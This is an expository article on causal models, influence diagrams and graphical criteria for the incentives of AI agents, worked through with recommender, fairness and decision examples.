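# Causal graphical models and game theory as tools for analysing the incentives of AI agents

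## Causal models and influence diagrams: the basic vocabulary

Incentive analysis is the study of what an AI system has reason to learn and to influence, given its objective and environment. It draws on two older fields: causal inference, which provides diagrams whose arrows stand for cause and effect, and game theory, which describes how decision-makers behave when each one's best choice depends on what the others do.

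An agent here is any system that optimises an objective in an environment. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) takes as its first example a program playing the Atari game Pong. A program that plays well will steer the ball to places the opponent cannot reach, and it will play better if it can learn where those places are. Nobody has to write either aim into the objective, because both follow from the objective and the environment together.

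The two questions are what a system that optimises well would benefit from knowing before it acts, and what it would benefit from changing. Designers care because some of these incentives are undesirable. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses two examples. A university wants a system that predicts applicants' grades accurately without treating applicants differently by gender or race. A content platform wants clicks, but does not want its recommender to get them by manipulating users with polarising posts.

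The claim that a recommender can change a user's opinion is about what would happen if it showed the user something else. Correlations cannot settle claims like this, so we need a causal model.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, each with its own random noise term and a function that computes the variable from its direct causes and that noise term. The noise terms are independent of one another and represent whatever the model leaves out. They are the only source of chance in the model, so fixing their values determines the value of every variable. No variable may cause itself, either directly or through other variables.

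Take a recommender that shows a user one post, either calm or polarising. A polarising post stirs the user's opinion and a calm one leaves it moderate. The user then clicks or does not, and the chance of a click depends on both the post and the opinion. The rates are illustrative:

| | Moderate opinion | Stirred opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Calm post | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Polarising post | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The model has three variables: the post D, the opinion O and the click U. The function for O gives a moderate opinion after a calm post and a stirred opinion after a polarising one. For U, let the noise be a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. The user clicks when this number is at or below a threshold that depends on the post and the opinion: 3 for a calm post and a moderate opinion, 4 for a calm post and a stirred opinion, 2 for a polarising post and a moderate opinion, and 6 for a polarising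 post and a stirred opinion. The post also needs a rule, so suppose for now that an editor shows everyone the calm one.

Two cells of the table never occur on their own, because no user in this model sees a calm post and ends up with a stirred opinion, or the reverse. The function for clicks still assigns values to those cells, and these values will matter later.

The graph of this model has the arrows D → O, D → U and O → U, one for each case in which a variable enters another variable's function. It shows each function's inputs but not the numbers. Everitt and colleagues (2019) separate the graph from the model, which is the graph plus the numbers, and this is useful because anything proved from the graph alone holds for every set of numbers. The separation also makes a missing arrow a stronger claim than an arrow, since an arrow from X to Y only permits Y to depend on X, while a missing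 arrow rules out any direct dependence, whatever the numbers.

### Seeing and doing

An intervention sets a variable from outside the model. A hard intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged, so all arrows into X disappear from the graph. A soft intervention replaces the function for X with a new function, so X can still respond to its causes. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general version in which X can also respond to new causes.

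Observing a value and setting it are different things, and a few numbers show how far apart they can be. Consider a second platform, on which the post has no effect on clicks at all. Half of its users are agitated. The recommender shows agitated users a polarising post 80% of the time, and other users 20% of the time. Agitated users click 60% of the time and the others 20%, whatever the post. Of all users, 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% are agitated and see a polarising post, while 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% are not agitated and see one. So 80% of the people who see a polarising post are agitated, and

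P(click | polarising) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52.

The same sum for calm posts gives 0.28. An analyst with nothing but the logs might well conclude that polarising posts nearly double the click rate. Now show everyone a polarising post. Half of the audience is agitated, as before, because showing a post does not alter who was agitated beforehand:

P(click | do(polarising)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40.

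Showing everyone a calm post also gives a click rate of 0.40, so the gap in the logs came entirely from the recommender's choice of audience. The calculations for seeing and doing use the same click rates, 0.6 and 0.2, but for seeing we weight them by the mix of users who got the post, and for doing we weight them by the mix in the whole population.

Replacing the recommender's rule with a coin toss is a soft intervention that makes the observed and interventional click rates agree. Agitated users no longer get more polarising posts than other users, so the click rate after a polarising post falls to 0.40 in the logs too. Randomised experiments work the same way.

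The logs can even make the worse action look better. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic where physicians give treatment A to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment B to everyone else. A is the better treatment, but the oldest fifth do not recover on either. With the model's one free parameter set to 0.1, nobody in the records recovers on A and 37.5% recover on B. But if everyone were given A, 40% would recover, and if everyone were given B, 30% would. Copying how often the physicians choose each treatment does not reproduce their recovery rate either, because the treatment then no longer depends on age. A program that cannot see age and gives A to a random 20% of patients and B to the rest gets a recovery rate of 32%, compared with the physicians' 30%.

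An analyst cannot tell from data alone which calculation to use. As Hammond, Everitt and colleagues explain in an introductory post for the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, one can factor the same joint distribution in either direction, and only the causal graph shows which factor an intervention replaces. The answer therefore depends on getting the graph right. On the second platform, for example, the graph needs a node for the user's mood. Without one, mood becomes part of the noise behind both the post and the click, which breaks the requirement that noise terms be independent. Bareinboim and colleagues permit shared noise and mark it with a two-headed arrow. Everitt and colleagues, in *Agent Incentives*, and Hammond and colleagues, in the paper on games, do not permit it, so their versions need a separate node for every common cause.

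An intervention also presupposes that somebody could, in principle, set the variable. A reader of the introductory post objected that someone must first divide the world into variables, and that an alien mind might divide it differently. The reply was that the post's variables fix a frame of reference. If there is a definite way to measure and set each variable, everyone who runs the same experiment will find the same distribution. "Post shown" easily meets this condition, but "opinion" meets it less clearly, because no platform can set it directly and two surveys may well measure different things.

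### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual question is about how a particular case that has already happened would have gone if something had been different. For example, would a user who saw the calm post and clicked still have clicked if the post had been polarising?

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose framework this literature uses, answers counterfactual questions in three steps. The first, *abduction*, is to infer which noise values could have produced what happened. The second, *action*, is to intervene on the model. The third, *prediction*, is to run the altered model with the inferred noise values.

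Hammond and colleagues illustrate the steps with a lawn in their introductory post. A sprinkler runs whenever it is not raining, and the grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler is on. Today the sprinkler is on and the grass is green, and we want to know whether the grass would have been green with the sprinkler off. We first infer from the running sprinkler that it is not raining (abduction). We then switch the sprinkler off in the model (action) and conclude that the grass would not be green, because there is neither rain nor sprinkler (prediction). Without abduction, we would not know whether it was raining, so the probability of green grass after switching the sprinkler off would equal the probability of rain.

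The user who clicked on the calm post must have had a noise number of 1, 2 or 3. If she had been shown a polarising post instead, her opinion would have been stirred and any number up to 6 would have produced a click, so she would certainly have clicked. But someone who clicked on a polarising post might not have clicked on a calm one, because her number could be anything from 1 to 6, and only half of those numbers produce a click on a calm post.

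These answers depend on more than the click rates. Suppose that with a polarising post and a stirred opinion, the numbers 5 to 10 produce a click, rather than 1 to 6. The click rate is still 0.6 and the other rates in the table are unchanged, so no experiment that sets posts and opinions and counts clicks could tell the two models apart. Yet the answer changes from "certainly" to "certainly not", because in the new model nobody who clicked on the calm post would have clicked on the polarising one.

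Pearl accordingly sorts causal questions into three levels, by what it takes to answer them:

- **Association** needs only a Bayesian network, which is a graph with a table of probabilities for each variable given its parents, the variables with arrows into it.
- **Intervention** needs a causal Bayesian network, in which the arrows also have to run from cause to effect.
- **Counterfactuals** need the functions and the noise, which is to say a structural causal model.

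Bareinboim and colleagues call the matching activities seeing, doing and imagining. A driver who asks whether braking hard will avoid an accident is asking about doing, while one who asks afterwards whether braking hard prevented the accident is asking about imagining. We can use a model at a higher level to answer every question from the levels below, but each step up requires stronger assumptions.

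Not everyone thinks the top step justifies the assumptions it requires. The statistician Philip Dawid works with a decision-theoretic account of causality that needs only a small extension of standard statistical methods. He finds it more straightforward, philosophically and mathematically, than approaches that use deterministic functions (Dawid, 2014). Hammond and colleagues use such functions but concede in their post that they are often hard to determine in practice. If no experiment can separate two sets of functions, as in the two-model example above, then a conclusion that holds under only one of them depends on the modeller's choice. This is a fair worry about any definition that relies on counterfactuals, as several in incentive analysis do.

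### Nested counterfactuals

Changing the post affects clicks both directly and through the user's opinion. The platform's designers object only to the indirect effect, so they need a way to isolate it. They can use a nested counterfactual, which is the value one variable would take if another had the value it would have had under some intervention.

It is easiest to picture as two runs of the same model with the same noise. In the first run, we change the editor's calm post to polarising and record the resulting opinion, "stirred". We discard everything else, including the click. In the second run, we leave the post calm, set the opinion to the value from the first run, and see whether the user clicks. On average, 0.4 of users click, compared with 0.3 before.

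$O_d$ is the opinion under the intervention do(D = d), and $U_{O_d}$ is the click when the opinion is set to $O_d$ and the post is left unchanged. The intervention on D therefore affects the click only through O.

One can isolate the direct route in the same way, by changing the post while holding the opinion at moderate, which gives a click rate of 0.2. Switching from calm to polarising posts therefore raises the click rate by 0.1 through opinion alone, lowers it by 0.1 through the direct route alone, and raises it by 0.3 when both routes are open. The separate effects do not add up to the total effect because a polarising post attracts a stirred user and puts off a moderate one. The effect through opinion also depends on the starting point. If the platform already shows polarising posts, changing opinions to what they would have been after a calm post lowers the click rate from 0.6 to 0.2.

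Setting the opinion to "stirred" by hand would give the same number in this example, but the results can differ when the post affects some users and not others. If a polarising post stirred only seven users in ten, the nested counterfactual would stir those seven and leave the other three moderate, for a click rate of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.37. Setting every opinion to "stirred" would still give 0.4, because it ignores what the post would actually have done to each person. The nested counterfactual belongs to Pearl's third level because it combines the post from one run with the opinion from another, a history that no user ever lives through.

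### Chains, forks, colliders and d-separation

Even without numbers, an analyst can use a graph to work out much of what each agent could learn from which variables. This depends on how each set of three neighbouring variables on a path is connected.

**Chains.** In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe a fitness tracker that estimates walking distance from the step count alone. The user's physical activity affects the step count, so the chain is activity → steps → distance. The distance estimate carries information about activity, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the step count, because knowing the middle variable of a chain blocks the path.

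The second platform has a **fork**, post ← mood → click, because mood affects both the post and the click. If we don't know a user's mood, the post tells us something about it, and so about the click. This is why the click rate is 0.52 after one post and 0.28 after the other. Knowing the middle variable of a fork also blocks the path. Among agitated users alone, for example, the click rate is 0.6 after either post.

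In a **collider**, two arrows meet at the middle variable, and the rule reverses. For example, a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm (burglar → alarm ← earthquake). Suppose that each has a probability of 0.1 on a given night, independently, and that the alarm rings if either occurs. Learning of an earthquake doesn't change the probability of a burglar if we don't know whether the alarm rang. If we know that it rang, the probability of a burglar rises to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. If we then learn that there was an earthquake, the probability falls back to 0.1, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. So a collider blocks the path until we learn the value of the middle variable or of one of its effects, such as a call from the security company.

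The general rule is called d-separation. A set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider where neither the middle variable nor any of its descendants (the variables it affects, directly or indirectly) is in the set. The set d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them, and it is easy to miss one. Hammond and colleagues' paper on games gives a graph in which C causes A and D, while D causes A and B. One path from A to B runs through D alone, and the other runs through C and then D. Knowing D blocks both paths, but knowing C blocks only the longer one, so A still carries information about B.

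If a set of variables d-separates two others, those two are independent given that set in every model on the graph. Without d-separation, they are dependent given the set in at least one such model, but may still be independent in the analyst's model.

### Decisions, utilities and policies

A causal influence diagram adds an agent to a causal model by dividing the nodes into three kinds. Chance nodes are ordinary variables. A decision node is a variable that has no function until the agent chooses one. A utility node has a numerical value, and the agent aims to maximise the expected sum of its utility nodes. Decisions are usually drawn as rectangles and utilities as diamonds.

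An arrow into a chance or utility node has the same meaning as in any causal graph. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes the variable before it decides. These arrows are called information links and are usually drawn dashed or dotted. A missing information link is also a substantive assumption, namely that the agent must decide without observing that variable. In the fitness example, a machine learning system recommends a calorie intake, and the best intake depends on physical activity. The only information link comes from the step count, so the system has to use step count as a proxy for physical activity.

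A policy is the rule, possibly random, that an agent uses to turn what it observes into a decision. In the lawn example, the owner, Mr Jones, sees whether it is raining, decides whether to run the sprinkler, and wants green grass. He has two possible observations and two possible actions, so he has four policies to choose from if he does not randomise. Running the sprinkler only in dry weather always gives green grass. So does running it whatever the weather, and the two policies are equally good because the diagram does not include the cost of water. Ties like this are common, so definitions of incentives have to cover cases where several policies are equally good.

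The policy is the function that the decision node lacked. Once the agent has chosen it, the diagram, together with its other functions and its noise, is an ordinary structural causal model, and interventions and counterfactuals work in it as before. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues call the model without the decision's function a structural causal influence model. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a policy as a soft intervention, which replaces whatever determined the action before.

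Decision analysts invented the diagrams in the mid-1970s, long before this use of them. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, recall that a single diagram replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees. Part of the motive was communication. In *Influence Diagrams*, Howard and Matheson (2005) observe that formal descriptions serve most people poorly because they have no training in mathematical expression. Researchers in automated reasoning paid the diagrams less attention. In Pearl's account, *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives* (2005), the early diagrams lacked a formal basis for features such as explicit independencies and efficient inference, and researchers focused instead on Bayesian networks, which they defined by those features.

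*Agent Incentives* relies on a hybrid of influence diagram and structural causal model that Dawid proposed in 2002 under the name "functional influence diagram", although he prefers to do without the functions. The turn towards AI came in 2019, when *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* compared leading proposals for safe artificial general intelligence by drawing each as a diagram that shows its objective and causal assumptions. Influence diagrams had traditionally helped a decision-maker to decide better. *Agent Incentives* instead uses them to predict what a system will do after training on a given objective.

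We can turn the recommender into such a diagram just by relabelling its nodes. The post is the decision, the opinion is a chance node, and the click is the utility, worth 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. No arrow enters the decision, so a policy is a choice of post, or a probability for each. Always showing the calm post yields 0.3 clicks per user, tossing a fair coin yields 0.45, and always showing the polarising post, the optimal policy, yields 0.6. That policy is optimal only because of its effect on opinions. If opinions were held at moderate, the polarising post would yield 0.2 clicks per user, fewer than the calm post.

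## Four kinds of incentive and how to read them from a graph

*Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, defines four kinds of incentive. These definitions give an exact meaning to claims such as "an optimal recommender shows polarising posts because of their effect on opinions". Value of information and response incentives concern what reaches a decision. Value of control and instrumental control incentives concern what the agent could gain by changing other variables. Each definition applies to a complete model, including its numbers, and comes with a test that uses only the graph's arrows.

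The definitions assume that the agent makes a single decision. This fits a classifier, which makes one prediction per case. It also fits an agent with a long task if we treat its choice of policy as the single decision.

### Value of information

An observation is *material* if the agent would do worse without it. To ask the same question about a variable X that the agent does not observe, we first add an arrow from X to the decision D. X has value of information if

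$$\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\ \text{without}\ X \to D \;<\; \max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\ \text{with}\ X \to D,$$

where π ranges over the policies available in each case and U is the sum of the agent's utilities.

Suppose a recommender can show a post about sport or a post about music. Half of its users like sport and half like music, and they click 60% of the time on a post that matches their interest and 20% of the time on one that doesn't. If the recommender can't see a user's interest, every policy gets 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 clicks per user. If it can, it matches every post to the user's interest and gets 0.6. The value of information is the difference, 0.2. We can't calculate this value for variables that the decision affects, such as the click, because adding an arrow from the variable to the decision would make a loop.

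The value of an observation depends on what else the agent sees. In the earlier burglar alarm example, the chance of a burglar is 0.1 and so is the chance of an earthquake. Suppose a householder earns 1 for calling the police when there is a burglar or not calling when there isn't, and 0 otherwise. Never calling earns 0.9 on average, and a news report of an earthquake can't improve on that, because an earthquake doesn't change the chance of a burglar. With the alarm alone, calling whenever it rings earns 0.91. With both the alarm and the report, she calls only when the alarm rings and there was no earthquake, which earns 0.99. The report is therefore worth nothing by itself, but 0.08 if she can also hear the alarm.

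The graphical criterion captures this through d-separation. An observation X is *requisite* if it is still connected to some utility that the decision can affect, once we know the decision and all the other observations:

$$X \not\perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Pa}^D$ is the set of observations and $U^D$ is the set of utilities downstream of D. A graph admits value of information for X if and only if X is requisite after we add the arrow X → D. In the alarm example, the path from the earthquake to the householder's payoff runs through the collider earthquake → alarm ← burglar, so it is open only if she observes the alarm.

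Soundness is the easier half of the proof. If the decision and the other observations d-separate X from the utilities, then the expected utility of each possible decision, given those observations, does not depend on X. The agent can therefore pick one possible value of X and act as if it always saw that value, without losing any expected utility.

Dropping several observations at once takes more care than dropping one. Suppose two thermometers always agree. An agent can ignore either one without loss if it can read the other, but it would lose information by ignoring both. The graphical test avoids this mistake because d-separation requires independence for every choice of probabilities, including those under which the thermometers disagree. Both thermometers are therefore requisite, although neither is material in this model. Everitt and colleagues use a property of d-separation to show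 that an agent can safely ignore all its nonrequisite observations at once.

Removing the arrows from all of these observations to the decision gives the *minimal reduction* of the graph. To find which arrows to remove, we check whether each observation is requisite in the original graph. At least one optimal policy uses only the observations that remain.

Proving that the test is complete requires a model in which X is worth observing. An open path shows only that the utility may depend on X, and knowing X might still not increase the utility the agent can get. An earlier attempt by Nielsen and Jensen didn't construct such a model, but Everitt and colleagues build one for any graph that passes the test. In the simplest case, they toss a coin somewhere on the open path between X and the utility and copy the result to both ends. The agent gets a utility of 1 if its decision matches the coin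 and −1 if it doesn't. It therefore always gets 1 if it observes X, and averages 0 if it doesn't.

If the open path has a collider, the construction works like encryption. Let X and S be separate coin tosses, and let the agent see whether they agree. The agent earns 1 if its decision matches S. Neither X nor whether the coins agree is useful alone, but together they reveal S. A path with more colliders requires the agent to decode more coins.

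### Response incentives

A variable can influence a decision without the agent ever observing it. A policy *responds* to X if, for some value x and some setting ε of the noise, intervening on X would change the decision:

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. We say "every" because more than one policy can be optimal. If one of them ignores X, an agent can optimise the objective without responding to X, although a particular trained system might still respond.

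*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors have broken beyond repair. The altitude has value of information because the pilot would like to know it, but there is no response incentive on it because it cannot affect what the pilot does. Some response incentives are desirable, such as an incentive for a system to respond to its shutdown button, while others are a cause for concern.

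A graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision. Soundness follows from the previous result that some optimal policy uses only the arrows in the minimal reduction. If X cannot reach the decision through those arrows, no intervention on X changes the decision under that policy. For completeness, Everitt and colleagues adapt the coin model so that X works as a switch on the path that carries the signal. When the switch is on, the agent receives the signal and earns 1. When it is off, the decision is independent of the coin and can match it no better than chance. Under an optimal policy, switching X off must therefore change the decision in at least some cases.

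### Race, gender and predicted grades

The university's grade predictor shows why we need two separate concepts. In the hypothetical cohort that Everitt and colleagues describe, a student's race affects which high school they attend, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their university grade. Gender affects none of these. The predictor sees the high school and the gender, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction:

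race → high school → education → grade → accuracy ← prediction

There are also arrows from high school and gender to the prediction.

To find the minimal reduction, we check these two arrows. High school is requisite, because the path through education and grade to accuracy stays open when we know the gender and the prediction. Every path from gender to accuracy goes through the prediction. Knowing the prediction blocks the direct path but opens a collider, gender → prediction ← high school. Knowing the high school blocks the path through that collider. So we delete the arrow from gender and keep the one from high school.

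The path race → high school → prediction remains, but no path from gender to the prediction does, so the graph admits a response incentive on race and not on gender. Race nevertheless has no value of information, because the predictor already observes the school and race adds no further information about the grade.

Suppose there are two racial groups of equal size and two schools. School A takes 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and school B takes the rest. Grades are either high or low, and 70% of students from A and 40% of students from B get high grades. The best prediction is "high" for students from A and "low" for students from B.

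| What the predictor sees | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| School | 65% |
| School and race | 65% |
| Neither | 55% |
| Race alone | 59% |

If the university removes the school from the inputs, the best predictor predicts "high" for everyone. Race no longer affects any prediction, so the response incentive disappears, but accuracy falls by ten percentage points to 55%. Race now has value of information, because including it would raise accuracy to 59%. This creates a new risk that race will leak into the data through something the designers overlooked, such as a postcode, and that the predictor will use it to improve accuracy.

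Response incentives matter for fairness because of their link with *counterfactual fairness*, a definition from Kusner and colleagues. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute A if changing the attribute would not change the distribution of decisions for people with a given attribute and given observations:

$$P(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathrm{pa}^D, a) = P(D = d \mid \mathrm{pa}^D, a).$$

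The predictor predicts "low" for a student from the second group who attended school B. To find out what it would have predicted if she had belonged to the first group, we need a function that determines which school a student attends, so we give each student a noise number from 1 to 10. Students in the first group attend A if their number is 8 or less, and students in the second group attend A if it is 2 or less. Since she attended B, her number is between 3 and 10. In six of these eight cases she would have attended A if she had been in the first group, so the prediction would have been "high" with probability 0.75. The left side of the equation is therefore 0.75 for d = "high", and the right side is 0. The policy is unfair in this sense even though race is not an input to the predictor.

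Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. If there is no response incentive, some optimal policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes, which makes it fair. The other direction is harder because a fair policy may randomise, so its decision can change with the attribute even though the probability of each decision stays the same. They turn any fair optimal policy into a deterministic one by always choosing the first option, in some fixed order, that the original policy might have chosen. The new policy is just as good and does not respond to the attribute, so there is no response incentive.

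Kusner and colleagues had already shown that a policy can be counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute only if that attribute is an ancestor of the decision. In the first version of the example, race and gender are both ancestors, so a predictor could be unfair with respect to either. The response incentive distinguishes unfairness that is necessary for accurate prediction from unfairness that is only compatible with it. A trained predictor may still treat men and women differently, for instance by using gender to choose between two equally good predictions.

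The theorem covers only this definition of fairness, which counts any influence of race on the decision as unfair. A university may well consider some routes of influence acceptable, perhaps those that run through what a student has learned. Everitt and colleagues leave a criterion for particular routes to future work.

### Value of control

For value of control, we ask whether the agent would gain from choosing how some other variable X is set. The agent picks a new function $g^X$ for X, with the same inputs as the old one, as well as its policy. X has positive value of control if

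$$\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;<\; \max_{\pi,\,g^X}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}].$$

In the sport and music example, a recommender that cannot see users' interests gets 0.4 clicks per user. If it could turn everyone into a sports fan, it would show sport to all of them and get 0.6, so the value of control for interest is 0.2. A recommender that can see users' interests gets 0.6 without changing them, so the value of control is zero. Control substitutes for information here because a recommender that sets users' interests already knows what they are.

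A graph admits positive value of control for X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility, whether or not that path passes through the decision. Everitt and colleagues prove completeness by constructing a model for each case. If the path avoids the decision, X is stuck at 0 and every later variable on the path copies it, so an agent that could set X to 1 would gain 1 more unit of utility. If the path passes through the decision, they reuse the switch from the response incentive proof but leave it off, so the agent gains by turning it on and letting the information through. The criterion is sound because an optimal policy can ignore the arrows that the minimal reduction leaves out. If X cannot reach a utility by the remaining arrows, changing its function cannot raise the best attainable utility.

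A variable can have value of control even if the agent has no power over it. In the fuller version of the content recommender, the system chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions, and the posts then influence those opinions. The graph allows the original opinions to have value of control, even though they were settled before the recommender did anything. The 2020 paper by Carey and colleagues describes the same limitation using a chess program. The program would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation, so resignation has value of control even if no move could bring it about. To predict behaviour, we also need to know what the agent can affect.

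### Instrumental control incentives

An instrumental control incentive exists where the agent can affect X and its utility depends on the effect. The definition uses the nested counterfactual $U_{X_d}$, which is the utility if X took the value it would have had under decision d, while the actual decision still had all its other effects. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given observations $\mathrm{pa}^D$, if for every optimal policy π* some alternative decision d gives

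$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D].$$

The recommender that chooses between calm and polarising posts has such an incentive on opinion. Its only optimal policy is to show the polarising post, which gets 0.6 clicks per user. That post would get only 0.2 if users' opinions were what they are after a calm post, so two thirds of its clicks come through the change in opinion.

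The graphical criterion is a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. Without one, either the decision cannot affect X, so $X_d$ equals X, or X cannot affect the utility, so its value makes no difference. A model in which X copies the decision and the utility copies X is enough to show completeness. The agent chooses 1 and earns 1, but would earn 0 if X behaved as though the agent had chosen 0. In the fuller recommender graph, the influenced opinions and the clicks meet the criterion, but the original opinions and the system's model of them do not. Designers can remove the incentive on influenced opinions by changing the objective so that no such path runs through them.

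The inequality is two-sided, so it shows that the effect through X matters, but we need the numbers to tell which way the agent will push X.

### What a graph admits and what a model has

The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion, but opinion has no value of control. If the recommender could set opinion directly, it would choose the best cell in the click table (0.6), which pairs a polarising post with a stirred opinion. It already gets that cell because the polarising post produces a stirred opinion. The graph still admits value of control for opinion because it has an arrow from opinion to clicks.

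These statements are consistent because a graph *admits* an incentive if at least one model on it has that incentive. The table below shows four models on the recommender's graph. In the second, a polarising post changes the opinions of only seven in ten users. In the third, the click rate is 0.3 after a calm post and 0.6 after a polarising one, whatever the user's opinion. In the fourth, opinions stay moderate after either post.

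| Model | Best click rate | Best rate if the agent also sets opinions | Rate with the best post, if opinions followed the other post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Seven in ten stirred | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Opinion irrelevant to clicks | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Opinion unaffected by posts | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A model has value of control if the second figure exceeds the first, and an instrumental control incentive if the third differs from the first. The original model has only the instrumental control incentive, the second has both, the third has neither, and the fourth has only value of control. So the same graph is compatible with all four combinations.

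If a graphical criterion does not admit an incentive, no model on the graph has it, so a designer can rule it out without knowing any numbers, provided that the graph is right. An admitted incentive may or may not be present, so the designer has to look at the numbers or assume the worst. The criteria also cannot rank incentives by size, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge.

Getting the graph right can be hard because different graphs can fit the same data. The original model and the one in which opinion is irrelevant to clicks give the same frequencies of posts, opinions and clicks under any policy, because in both models every polarising post comes with a stirred opinion and a click rate of 0.6. An analyst could therefore fit the original platform's data perfectly with a graph that has no arrow from opinion to clicks, and would wrongly conclude that the recommender has no incentive to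 influence opinions. Only an experiment that changed opinions independently of posts could reveal the mistake. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of graphs to show why arrows must represent real causation. Value of information doesn't require causal arrows, because its criterion depends only on which variables are independent of each other.

Incentives also differ from side effects. Suppose that polarising posts make users quarrel with their families, and that the quarrels don't affect clicks. Every optimal policy will cause quarrels, but there is no path from quarrels to the utility, so there is no instrumental control incentive. If something prevented posts from causing quarrels, the recommender would get just as many clicks and behave as before. A designer who wants to find all the harm a system will cause therefore also needs to check the variables that the decision affects but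 that don't affect the utility. A later revision of the 2020 paper by Carey and colleagues adds the term "impact incentives" for the variables an agent will affect, intentionally or not.

### Several decisions

Many systems make a series of decisions, and the value of an early observation may depend on what the agent does later. One approach is to fix the policies for the later decisions, which turns those decisions into ordinary chance nodes. The alternative is to use a criterion that handles several decisions at once. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) proved the first complete criterion of this kind in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*.

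The result covers *soluble* diagrams, in which the decisions can be ordered so that the agent can always find the best rule for each decision without knowing what rules it followed for the earlier ones. To check this on a graph, we give each decision an extra parent that represents its policy. The diagram is soluble if, for some ordering, each decision and its observations d-separate the earlier policies from the utilities that the decision can affect. This condition always holds for an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done, and it holds for some forgetful agents too.

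The condition fails in a simple case with two decisions. The first is which signal to send after seeing how a coin landed. The second is a guess about how the coin landed, based only on the signal. "Left" could mean heads or tails depending on the signalling rule, so nobody can choose the best guessing rule without knowing the signalling rule.

For soluble diagrams, the minimal reduction takes several rounds, because deleting one arrow can make another nonrequisite. Suppose a platform sees a user's device and picks a survey format. Later it sees the survey answer and the user's actual interest, and picks a post. The device and the format both affect the answer, but clicks depend only on the interest and the post.

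1. At first, the device is requisite for the choice of format, because it can affect clicks by way of the survey answer and then the post.
2. The answer is nonrequisite for the choice of post, because the platform already knows the interest. We delete the arrow from the answer to the post.
3. The choice of format now has no path to clicks. The device is therefore nonrequisite as well, and we delete its arrow too.

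Nilsson and Lauritzen showed in 2000 that the order of deletion does not affect the final graph, and that a deleted observation never has value of information. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved conversely that if the arrow from a chance node survives, some model on the graph gives that node positive value of information.

The old coin construction is not enough to prove this. Suppose the first decision sees a coin and can affect the utility only through a second decision that also sees the coin. If the agent earns a point when the second decision matches the coin, the first decision contributes nothing. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, illustrate a fix, which is to add a code of two random bits and let the first decision determine which bit the second one sees. The agent earns one point if the second decision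 reports a correct bit along with its position, and another if the reported position matches the coin. To guarantee both points, the first decision must reveal the bit whose position matches the coin, which it can do reliably only if it sees the coin. The agent then earns 2 points. If the first decision doesn't see the coin, it reveals the wrong bit half the time and the agent has to guess the right one, so the agent earns 1.75 on average.

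In a longer series, the proof needs a task like this for each decision that has to pass information on. Van Merwijk and colleagues organise these tasks into a tree. To keep the tree manageable, they first transform the graph into a tidier one, using steps that guarantee that any value of information in the new graph is also present in the original.

The theorem does not cover observations of the agent's own past decisions, where the criterion gives false positives. Suppose an agent makes two choices and earns 1 if they match. The first choice is requisite for the second, but the agent can plan to choose "left" both times, so it doesn't need to remember what it did.

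Insoluble diagrams are harder still. In the signalling example, the past decision is worth remembering because the agent guesses correctly every time with the signal and half the time without it. Lee and Bareinboim published a criterion in 2020 that applies to insoluble diagrams and to past decisions. It is sound, but nobody has shown whether it is complete. In the 2024 paper, Carey and colleagues prove part of what completeness would require. The criterion rules out an observation only if several conditions hold. The first is roughly that the agent's policy carries no further information about the outcome, given the decisions and the other observations. The signalling example violates this condition, because someone who knows the guess but not the signal can still learn from the policy how likely the guess is to be right. The theorem that Carey and colleagues prove applies to graphs in which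 this condition fails for every observation, every decision can affect the outcome, and every observation can carry extra information about the outcome. In such graphs, each observation has positive value of information in some model.

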